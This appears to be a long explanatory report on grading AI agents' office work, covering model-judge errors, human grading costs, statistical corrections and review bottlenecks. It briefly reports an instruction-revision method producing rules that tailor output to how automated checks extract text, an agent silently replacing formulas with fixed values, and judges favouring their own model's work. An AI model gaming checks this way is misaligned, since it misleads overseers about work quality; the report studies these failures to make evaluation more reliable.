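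The judge matched people on 94.7% of the 150 runs, but every error was a pass for a run that had failed. If about half of the runs had failed, the judge passed roughly one failed run in nine, which could lead someone relying on it to trust an agent too much. Barres and colleagues accept that their published pass rates may therefore be too high.

The judge also agreed with reviewers less often about whether an agent had kept a confidence, at 81.7% compared with 93.6% for other checks. These breaches are among the most serious in the benchmark because nobody can take back a disclosure. Reviewers also agreed less with each other on these checks, so better judges may not be enough if people haven't settled what counts as hinting at a secret.

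Model judges can be more lenient or stricter overall than people. FINCH's judge gave both agents higher pass rates than people did, while WordEval's judge passed slightly fewer documents than people did (61% against 65%). Even so, the documents it passed included 11 that people had rejected. That number matters most to someone who plans to send out work unread, because rejecting good documents elsewhere doesn't make those 11 any safer to send.

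### Mistakes that judges share with agents

A judge built on the same kind of model as the agent may misread an instruction in the same way. For example, a parcel company's director might want fewer than 40 words on each slide. If the agent and the judge both assume that chart labels don't count, the judge will find the deck correct. The two may also have the same gap in their knowledge of tax law, or favor the same style of writing.

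GDPval's judge, an OpenAI model, came closest to the experts' level of agreement on work from other companies' models, and was further from it on work from capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier research showing that models often favour their own answers. Using a judge from another company should reduce this bias, but probably won't remove it, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

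Shared mistakes matter more when a judge also helps to choose or improve the work. In one GDPval experiment, a GPT-5 judge picked the best of four attempts at each task. A judge used this way tends to select attempts it overrates as well as good ones. If the same judge then grades the winning attempt, its score will be too high, even if it agreed well with people on ordinary work.

Agents can also adapt to deterministic checks. Liu and colleagues tested ACE, a method that revises an agent's instructions using feedback from earlier tasks. It produced 72 new rules, including sensible advice about using native Office objects and checking numbers against their sources. Some rules targeted the way the checks extract text by recommending that key numbers be repeated in both tables and text boxes. This may help a program find the numbers, but a person would see a cluttered slide. A rising automatic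 score is therefore weak evidence of better work until people have looked at the new files.

### When the program is right

When a program and a human grader disagree, the human may be wrong. *FINCH* reports cases in which an agent had silently replaced formulas with fixed values and the human graders missed it. The workbook displayed the same numbers, but a program that compares the stored contents of every cell finds the change. When the judge catches an error that people missed, its agreement with them falls in the official count.

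An automated check may detect a fault but penalize it less than a person would. Liu and colleagues replaced formulas with constants in seven spreadsheet tasks, and the automatic scores fell only to between 75% and 79% of full marks. A client who needs to change the workbook's assumptions might find it useless, because it no longer recalculates.

CoworkerBench's reviewers also moved toward the judge's view after seeing its rulings. Individual reviewers had initially disagreed with it on 6.9% of checks, but their final consensus differed from it on only 2.2%. Conformity may explain some of this shift, but the quoted evidence probably also drew their attention to emails they had overlooked.

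A person can settle such a dispute quickly when a property checker reports the footnote format it found, and fairly quickly when a model judge quotes a sentence. A similarity score of 0.98 gives the person almost nothing to check.

Automated graders and people may find the same thing in a file but differ on whether it is a fault. The *FINCH* judge sometimes penalised an agent for harmlessly replacing a formula with a constant. In the parcel company's workbook, the same change would break the instruction to leave everything else alone.

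## What human grading costs

Patwardhan and colleagues found that GDPval's experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a task the first time they saw it. Professionals estimated that doing the tasks themselves took an average of 404 minutes, and other experts checked those estimates. The researchers priced both at the median US wage for each occupation, which gives $86 for grading and $361 for the work. Grading therefore took about 27% as long as doing the task and cost about 24% as much.

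The prices are probably too low. $86 for 109 minutes is about $47 an hour, and the researchers concede that experts this experienced would cost more on the open market. Reviews may take less time in other settings, because experts get faster as they become familiar with a task, and GDPval's graders had to study a second deliverable for comparison. A manager who wrote the instruction and has only one deck to check could be quicker.

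### The bill for one model's score

GDPval's protocol requires nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. At the first-review rate, these would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000. One person working full time would need 21 months. Scoring all seven models in the original study would take about 25,000 hours and cost $1.2 million.

These figures are an illustration, not a record of what OpenAI paid. Some of the gradings may have been repeats, and experts sometimes ranked more than two deliverables in one sitting. Patwardhan and colleagues say only that the average time across all comparisons was "over an hour". If it was barely over an hour, grading one model would take about 2,000 hours and cost about $94,000.

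At the same wages, paying professionals to do all 220 tasks would cost about $79,000, less than half the cost of grading one model at the first-review rate. The professionals' work can also be reused for every later model, but each new model needs its own grading.

### What expert graders charge

Advertised pay varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, which collects listings from dozens of platforms, showed a median of $50 an hour and a typical range of $35 to $150 on 5 December 2026. The median is close to GDPval's wage basis, but it covers transcription and simple labelling as well as expert work. Mercor's listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers postgraduate students, or people with two or three years' experience, $50 to $60 an hour to write research questions, answers and evaluation materials.

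Specialists can earn much more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, gives advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and $120 for software engineers. Rates also vary by platform. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists median advertised rates of $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents. That category is broad, so some of the gap probably reflects differences in work and qualifications.

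Average pay at Mercor in October 2026 was $110 an hour, according to EconoTimes' short article *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour*, which doesn't explain how the figure was calculated. At that rate, graders' pay for 3,600 hours would be about $400,000. A client would pay more, because the platform takes a share. Contractors' pay is about two thirds of Mercor's revenue, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of a company financial document that The Information obtained in July. A client's bill would then be roughly $590,000, three and a half times the figure based on median wages.

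The size of the grading market is hard to estimate because companies don't report grading separately from writing rubrics and training examples. Mercor's accounts show the scale of the wider business. Its chief executive said that annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June, meaning that a year at June's rate would bring in that much (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). Actual revenue for the first half of the year was $614 million, up 70% on a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, cautions that the headline revenue is gross, so it includes money Mercor passes on to its contractors. Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake AI sell similar services.

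Mercor now wants to sell evaluation to ordinary companies too. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, describes building tests from each customer's own workflows and standards. Foody counts more than five million experts in Mercor's network, but only about 30,000 work in a given week, according to Mercor's own figure in 凤凰网's Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). If two thirds of the first-half revenue went to contractors at $110 an hour, those 30,000 people averaged about five hours a week each.

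Irregular work like this can make grading worse. The feature follows a writer, Katya, who joined a Mercor project with several hundred people drafting questions, model answers and detailed criteria. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and then cancelled it. Her next offer, to evaluate chatbot conversations, came on a Sunday evening. The training call was 45 minutes after she signed, and she worked until she had to sleep. A client who stops and starts projects this way loses graders who have learned the rubric and pays again for the next group's slow first reviews.

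Outside graders often need to see a client's documents, which adds a security risk on top of their hourly rate. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a data breach in spring 2026 and had not resumed it as of July.

### How much precision the money buys

Suppose two models differ by five percentage points in their true win rate, and a team wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each model wins about half its comparisons, the number needed for each is:

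n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570

GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per model look like more than enough. But the formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, and the nine on each task tend to go the same way. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, which is 0 if the result of one comparison gives no information about the others on the same task, and 1 if all nine always go the same way. The number of independent comparisons that would be equally informative is:

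effective number = total ÷ (1 + (comparisons per task − 1) × correlation)

Patwardhan and colleagues don't report the correlation. If it is 0.3, the 1,980 comparisons give as much information as about 580 independent ones (1,980 ÷ 3.4). That number would be 1,100 if the correlation were 0.1, and about 400 if it were 0.5.

The table shows what a team gets for its money on GDPval's 220 tasks, using the first-review rate and a correlation of 0.3.

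| Comparisons per task | Hours | Cost | Effective number | Margin of error on the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | $19,000 | 220 | ±6.6 points |
| 3 | 1,200 | $57,000 | 410 | ±4.8 points |
| 9 | 3,600 | $170,000 | 580 | ±4.1 points |
| 27 | 10,800 | $511,000 | 675 | ±3.8 points |

Going from three comparisons per task to nine triples the cost and narrows the margin by less than a point. On these assumptions, adding graders would never be enough to detect a five-point difference reliably, because the effective number of comparisons cannot exceed 220 ÷ 0.3, or about 730. The team would need more tasks, each with its own instruction, source files, professional deliverable and reviews.

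With 580 effective comparisons per model, the chance of detecting a five-point difference is only about 40%, and it reaches 80% when the difference is about eight points. The actual chances are somewhat higher because both models attempt the same tasks, and a hard task tends to lower both scores. Still, a gap of two or three points between models on a benchmark of this size is weak evidence of a real difference.

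Automated grading costs less than human grading but doesn't necessarily reduce the uncertainty. The open-source project Inspect Evals ran GPT-5, at its low reasoning setting, on Patwardhan and colleagues' public tasks and sent the results to OpenAI's free automated grader. The grader graded 219 deliverables three times each, and the score was 47.3%, plus or minus 6.2 points. That margin is about what one human comparison per task would give, which is what we would expect if repeated grading by the same program adds little information.

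The model scored 34.6% on OpenAI's own leaderboard, far outside the margin of error. Inspect Evals had given the model different tools, and the two scores may also have come from different graders. A margin of error covers only sampling error, so a team can pay for a precise score that is still off by ten points because of its harness or its graders' habits.

### When checking takes longer than doing

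For someone who wants a job done, the question is whether an agent saves time once a person has checked its work. In the simplest version of Patwardhan and colleagues' model, the agent gets one try before the expert does the whole task by hand:

expected time = model time + review time + (1 − success rate) × human time

This is less than the human time alone when:

success rate > (model time + review time) ÷ human time

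If the review takes 109 minutes and the task takes 404, the agent has to succeed at least 27% of the time to break even, and slightly more when its own working time is included. The researchers also consider an expert who keeps running the agent until it succeeds. The expected time is then the agent's working time plus the review time, divided by the success rate, and the break-even point is the same. Their published results fit the formula.

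| Model | Success rate | Break-even rate | Speed with one try | Speed with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 27.3% | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 27.5% | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 27.6% | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 28.1% | 1.12× | 1.39× |

Speeds are relative to an expert working without AI. GPT-4o falls below the break-even rate and slows the expert down, o4-mini saves barely enough time to make up for the time spent reviewing its work, and the other two models save time overall. Repeated tries make both the gains and the losses larger. The gains in the column for repeated tries are optimistic because they are calculated as if every attempt had the same chance of success, but an agent that can't do a particular task will keep failing at it.

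Task times vary a lot around the average. A quarter of the tasks take a professional less than two and a half hours, and if reviewing one of those took the full 109 minutes, the agent would have to succeed about three times in four to break even. Short tasks probably need shorter reviews, but the researchers don't give review times by task length. Elsewhere in the paper, they give a mean time of 9.5 hours for the same 220 tasks, which would lower the overall break-even rate to 19%.

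The standard for success is also high, because the agent's deliverable has to beat the professional's. A manager would accept work that is good enough, and experts rated about half of the GPT-5 losses they re-examined as usable. If half of the deliverables that didn't win were usable, GPT-5's success rate would be about 70% and its speedup about 1.7×. The formula also assumes that the expert throws away a failed deliverable, when repairing it would often be quicker, and that the professional's own work is always acceptable and never needs review.

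Those assumptions make agents look worse than they are, but others make them look better. The formula ignores the time it takes to write an instruction as detailed as GDPval's. More importantly, it assumes that the review works. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can determine whether an agent is worth using.

Including fees for running the model, GPT-5 with one try costs $307 per task, $54 less than the $361 for the expert alone. Experts rated about 3% of its losses as catastrophic. GPT-5 failed to win 61% of the time, so roughly 1.8% of its deliverables would be catastrophic if none of the winning ones were. If reviewers miss 40% of these, the share of errors people typically miss when they inspect spreadsheets, about seven catastrophic deliverables would get through in every 1,000 tasks. They would cancel the whole saving if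 they cost more than about $7,400 each, and a wrong diagnosis could easily cost more than that. However, catastrophic errors may be easier to spot than a wrong formula, and professionals make them too, so only the additional ones should count against the agent.

The formula also favors careless review because it has no term for missed errors. An expert who halved the review time would lower the break-even rate to about 13%, and the calculation would show only a gain, no matter how many errors the expert then missed.

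As agents improve, review takes up a larger share of the remaining time. Even an agent that worked instantly and always succeeded would make the expert only 3.7 times as fast if each deliverable still took 109 minutes to check.

### Review as the bottleneck in programming

Programmers reached this point before most office workers because they already review each other's work and began using agents early. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. The measure was pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go in. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

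The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average active developer submitted 44 pull requests, up from 21 in early 2025. The total number of pull requests was 3.1 times its earlier level, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
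| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

By these figures, the absolute number of reviews with comments rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. People evidently had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and the extra work was merged without it. Volume was so much higher that about as many pull requests were now merged without any human review as the company had produced in total in early 2025.

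Careful review also stayed slow. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They drew slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision, so He and colleagues attribute the delay to overstretched reviewers rather than worse code. The company's overall delays eventually shortened because more changes skipped substantive review, but the wait for substantive review never returned to its earlier length.

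The researchers found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This evidence is reassuring but limited, because people don't reverse a faulty change until they notice the fault, and neither measure covers code that will be hard to maintain. The researchers also studied only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit spending on AI tools.

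The same shift would be riskier for office files. Programmers usually have automatic tests to catch what reviewers miss and can reverse a bad change, but the parcel company can't take back a deck once the board has seen the driver's name. He and colleagues advise companies to plan review capacity as carefully as output, set targets for how much work people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance what may go through without human review.

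## Making a limited number of human judgments go further

A team with more deliverables than its people can read has to choose which ones they grade. It can then use their verdicts to correct the automated verdicts on the rest. It can also give graders software that points to likely faults, or set tasks whose results a program can check.

### Choosing what people read

Suppose the parcel company's agents produce 1,000 decks and workbooks in a quarter. Code checks the stored properties of every file, and a model judge grades every deliverable against the whole list of requirements. The judge is cheap enough to do this, since Dev and colleagues put its cost at less than a thousandth of a nonexpert grader's. People then read:

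- every deliverable on which the code and the judge disagree
- every deliverable where a missed fault would do serious harm, such as a filing for a regulator, whatever the automated verdicts
- a random share of all the others, including those that the code and the judge both passed.

When the code and the judge both miss a fault, only the random share can bring it to a person's attention, so that share is worth keeping even though most of those deliverables turn out to be fine. Leaving aside the high-stakes work, the quarter might look like this.

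| Automated verdicts | Deliverables | Read by people | Sound, of those read | Estimated sound in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 600 | 75 | 69 | 552 |
| Both fail | 250 | 25 | 5 | 50 |
| Disagree | 150 | 150 | 60 | 60 |

People found six faulty deliverables among the 75 that had passed both checks, which suggests about 48 in the group of 600. The sample is small, so the true number could be between about 20 and 100. If people had read only the disputed work, they would have found none of these six.

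The team also has to record why it chose each deliverable for people to read. Estimating each group separately gives about 662 sound deliverables out of the 1,000, or 66%. Averaging over everything people read would give 54%, because they read all of the doubtful cases and few of the easy ones. Statistical methods for combining human and automated verdicts also depend on how the deliverables were chosen. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume the choice of what people label doesn't depend on earlier results, although newer ones allow it to.

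If people read a random sample of 75 passes and find nothing wrong, up to 4% of all the passes could still be faulty, by a common rule of thumb that divides three by the number read. To show that fewer than 1% are faulty, they would have to read 300 without finding a fault, assuming they don't miss any.

There is good evidence that automated graders share mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several language models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were deletions, one of which removed a statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

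Adding judges helps less than you might expect from their number. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their verdicts carried about as much information as two independent votes. Giving more weight to the accurate judges, including by Dawid and Skene's method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), four judges were all wrong on the same 17% to 32% of items in most of the sets of graded work. Many of those errors may have been small, since the scores had several levels.

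Sending people the items a model judge is unsure about won't catch the ones it gets confidently wrong. Checking for disagreement with other models may not catch them either. On 84 items that one judge had got confidently wrong, the median score from three other models was the same wrong answer 73 times.

### Correcting the judge's pass rate

A judge's raw pass rate counts sound work that it recognised together with faulty work that it let through:

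observed pass rate = true pass rate × (1 − false-fail rate) + (1 − true pass rate) × false-pass rate

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate − false-pass rate) ÷ (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate)

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The same calculation can adjust human graders' results when planted faults have been used to measure how much the graders miss. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

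WordEval's model judge wrongly passed 12.1% of faulty documents and wrongly failed 12.0% of sound ones. If it passed 70% of a new batch, the corrected pass rate would be (0.70 − 0.121) ÷ (1 − 0.121 − 0.120), or about 76%. On WordEval's own sample, the judge passed 158 of 258 documents, or 61.2%. The formula corrects this to 64.7%, the same share that people passed, but this match checks only the arithmetic because the error rates came from the same 258 documents.

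The correction can raise or lower a score. With these error rates, an agent that truly succeeds 20% of the time would appear to succeed 27% of the time, and one that truly succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed 80%. Raw scores therefore make weak agents look better and strong ones look worse, and the 70-point difference between these two agents shrinks to 53 points.

The corrected figure is also less certain than the raw one. If the judge had graded 1,000 new documents, the usual margin of error on its 70% would be about three points either way, which wrongly excludes 76%. Lee and colleagues' interval runs from about 70% to 83% because it also accounts for the uncertainty in the judge's error rates, which people measured on only 91 faulty and 167 sound documents. Even if the judge graded a million more documents, the margin would still be about 5.5 points.

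If people had read 258 of the new documents themselves, the margin would have been about 5.2 points, so here the judge would have saved no human grading. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge whose two error rates are equal cannot beat the same number of human grades at any pass rate if it is right less than 85% of the time. If both error rates are about 12%, the judge does better only when the true pass rate is between about 24% and 76%. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though a small model was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

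The method's main advantage is that a team can reuse the same human grades to correct later batches, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. The team can also choose the mix of sound and faulty examples in the calibration set. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each to get rough error rates, then using those rates to decide how to split the remaining examples. For a judge like WordEval's and an observed pass rate of 70%, their rule gives about three faulty examples for every seven sound ones.

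### Combining human and automated verdicts

Another method skips the error rates and measures directly how far the judge's average is from people's. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few reliable measurements and many predictions from a machine-learning system. For grading, it works like this:

1. The judge grades the whole batch, say 1,100 deliverables.
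2. People grade 100 of them, chosen at random.
3. The team compares the two pass rates on those 100. Suppose the judge passed 68 and people passed 74, so the judge was six points too low.
4. It applies the difference to the other 1,000. If the judge passed 70% of them, the corrected rate is 76%.

The margin of error depends mainly on how often the judge and people disagree:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the judge's errors ÷ number people read + variance of the judge's verdicts ÷ number unread)

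If the judge wrongly failed nine of the 100 deliverables and wrongly passed three, the variances are about 0.116 and 0.21, and the margin is 7.3 points. The 100 human verdicts alone would give an estimate of 74% with a margin of 8.6 points.

With a poor judge, the method can do worse than ignoring the judge. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this: it uses the data to set how much weight the judge's verdicts get, from none to full. In the example, the best weight is about 0.6, which gives a corrected rate of 75% and a margin of 6.3 points. Without the judge, it would take nearly 190 human grades, rather than 100, to get a margin that small.

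*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives rules of thumb for when this is worth doing, based on the squared correlation between the judge's scores and people's. At 0.4, a set of human grades is about as useful as one and a half times as many would be without the judge. Below 0.2, a team might as well discard the judge's scores. WordEval's judge reaches about 0.55. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades for each system under comparison, and warns against adjusting the judge's prompt on the same deliverables that are later used to correct its scores, because the judge will then look more accurate than it is.

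Even when a judge agrees well with people, it can be misleading to treat its scores as if people had given them, which is a common shortcut. In one case in Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a kappa of 0.81, "almost perfect" by the usual labels, led to a false finding about 37% of the time that two equally good systems differed. On rating scales, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. A likely reason is that a judge can agree with people on nearly everything and still score, say, longer reports too high. Its scores then contain little random variation, so even a small bias looks like a real difference.

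### Helping graders find faults

In 2024 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to comment on faults in code written by ChatGPT. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, and people preferred its comments to human ones 63% of the time on mistakes ChatGPT had made naturally. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms.

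A newer experiment involved work much closer to checking a deliverable against a list. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) asked 66 law students to review debt-collection cases in which the debtor hadn't responded. The files averaged 55 pages, and the students had ten minutes to decide whether each case met seven legal requirements. In half the reviews, students could see an AI assistant's recommendation on each requirement, with quotations from the file that they could click to check.

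Students with the assistant were right about 5 percentage points more often and took 26% less time per requirement. For the five requirements that some cases failed, the published results imply roughly these totals over 204 reviews in each group:

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Real defects found, of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| False alarms | 128 | 70 |

The assistant mostly stopped students from rejecting sound cases. Six of the eight extra defects came from one requirement, that the creditor not request more than the original complaint did. Students gained the most speed where they would otherwise have had to search many pages for a date or an address. They gained little when tracing who had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning.

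Students who used the assistant sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students got right, but they caught most of its mistakes. The quotations may have helped them do so, since checking a quoted date takes seconds, but the study couldn't test this because it had no group that saw recommendations without quotations. The assistant alone was also more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements, and within about three points of the students who used it. An expert reviewer might have improved more on the assistant's accuracy, or benefited less from its help.

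An assistant can quote a wrong figure, but it can't quote something the agent left out. Lists of possible faults can also be long. The best system in Litvak's test made 512 comments on ten papers to catch its 71 planted errors. Litvak didn't check whether the other comments were false alarms or real weaknesses in the original papers. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), models from different companies reviewed work by Claude Opus 4.6. Their combined reviews matched only 56.7% of the planted errors and included false alarms.

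A short list also gives little information about how well the work was done. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on manuscripts from a single venue and concluded that the models could suggest comments under human oversight but shouldn't score or screen papers.

### Designing tasks that need less grading

Whoever sets a task can also make the result easier to check. Park and colleagues did this for WordEval by starting from the commands Word offers instead of from requests people had made. They found 2,569 distinct commands, 1,150 of which change a document in a way that code can verify. The others, such as zooming, copying or dictation, leave nothing in the file or have no predictable result. The benchmark uses 231 commands.

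For each command, a program builds a document the command will work on, uses Word to make the reference version, and writes an instruction naming the operation and something visible to apply it to. The program sets and reads the properties through the same interface, so it can check an agent's result without interpreting it. It can also generate up to eight versions of a task with different settings. People reviewed every case before release, but nobody has to grade each new agent's 642 documents.

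This approach is less realistic because the documents are artificial, and the researchers caution against treating the scores as a measure of people's productivity or of performance on natural documents. Liu and colleagues started from more realistic requests in public benchmarks, fixed the input files and specified which files the agent had to deliver. Code could then do all the scoring for Word and Excel tasks, though its scores on Word tasks still differed noticeably from people's.

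The parcel company's director could use the same idea on a small scale by asking for slides that put each of the fifteen figures in a labelled table cell, along with a list of the workbook cells the figures came from. A program could then compare the slides with the workbook in seconds. Someone would still have to check that the list points to the right cells, but only once if the layout stays the same next quarter.

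Some edits can be checked without a human grader by having the agent undo them and comparing the result with the original, as in DELEGATE-52's round trips. The director could test an agent this way by having it split the complaints sheet into one sheet per depot and then merge them again. Any difference from the original shows that there was an error, but not which step caused it. An agent that does nothing both times also returns a perfect copy, so a separate check has to confirm that the split took place.

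Many instructions allow neither approach. Shortening a report discards text that nobody could restore from the shorter version. Code can't test whether a letter is persuasive, and whether a memo hints at the closure of the Lisbon office depends on what its readers will infer. The practical course is to have code test what it can, such as the word limit, and have people judge the rest. If an author instead drops every instruction that code can't test, grading will need no human judgment, but the task will be a different one.

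### When the error rates go out of date

A judge's error rates describe how it handled particular agents' work on particular kinds of task. Lee and colleagues show that the error-rate formula still holds when only the agents' success rate changes. A correction from prediction-powered inference generally doesn't carry over. Suppose a much weaker agent truly succeeds 20% of the time. The judge would put its success rate at 27%, and adding the six-point correction from the earlier example would raise that to 33%, further from the true rate.

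The error rates can change too, because agents differ in the kinds of mistakes they make. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. By those answers, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the LLM judge was bad at spotting Gemma's wrong answers.

| How Fiedler estimated Gemma's lead | Result, in points |
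|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 |
| Error-rate formula, with one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 |
| PPI++, with human labels for each model | +14.9 |

Sharing the error rates made the comparison much worse, and the margin of error around −33 did not show that the sign was wrong. Even separate labels exaggerated the lead. The judge was very weak here. One minus the sum of its two error rates was 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.76 for WordEval's judge, and the formula divides by this number, so a small value magnifies any mismatch. But the formula also gave a false lead in mathematics, where the judge was better and the models were nearly tied.

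A new generation of agents could mislead a good judge in the same way. Suppose the next agent gets 90% of its Word edits right, but the faults in the rest are so subtle that the judge passes 60% of the faulty edits instead of 12.1%. The judge would pass about 85% of the work, and the team would correct this to 96% using the old error rates. They would believe that 4% of the documents were faulty when 10% were. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge a related problem in their study of ChatGPT conversations. Their judge was far more capable than the models it assessed, which may have helped it find their failures, and nobody monitoring the newest models has such a judge.

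One warning sign is a corrected pass rate above 100%, which is impossible. With WordEval's error rates, this happens whenever the observed rate is above 88%. If the excess is more than chance can explain, the old error rates no longer apply.

The team should therefore run a human audit when the model, the harness, the kind of task or a requirement changes, rather than on a fixed schedule. Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's error rates separately for each model before deciding whether models can share them. Checking a new judge takes less human work, because the team can run it on deliverables that people have already graded. The team should repeat that test regularly, even if it hasn't changed anything. Litvak points out that providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, and the commercial tools in that study had no version numbers. Between audits, the random share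 of everyday work can reveal gradual, unannounced changes.

These audits take longer as agents improve. If 95% of an agent's work is sound and the judge still misses 12% of the faults, people have to read about 140 passed deliverables to find one that the judge should have rejected. This would take about 250 hours at 109 minutes per deliverable, the time GDPval's experts took for a first review. Planting known faults in sound files takes much less work, and the error-rate formula can use the result, but the team still needs the random share to learn what kinds of fault to plant.
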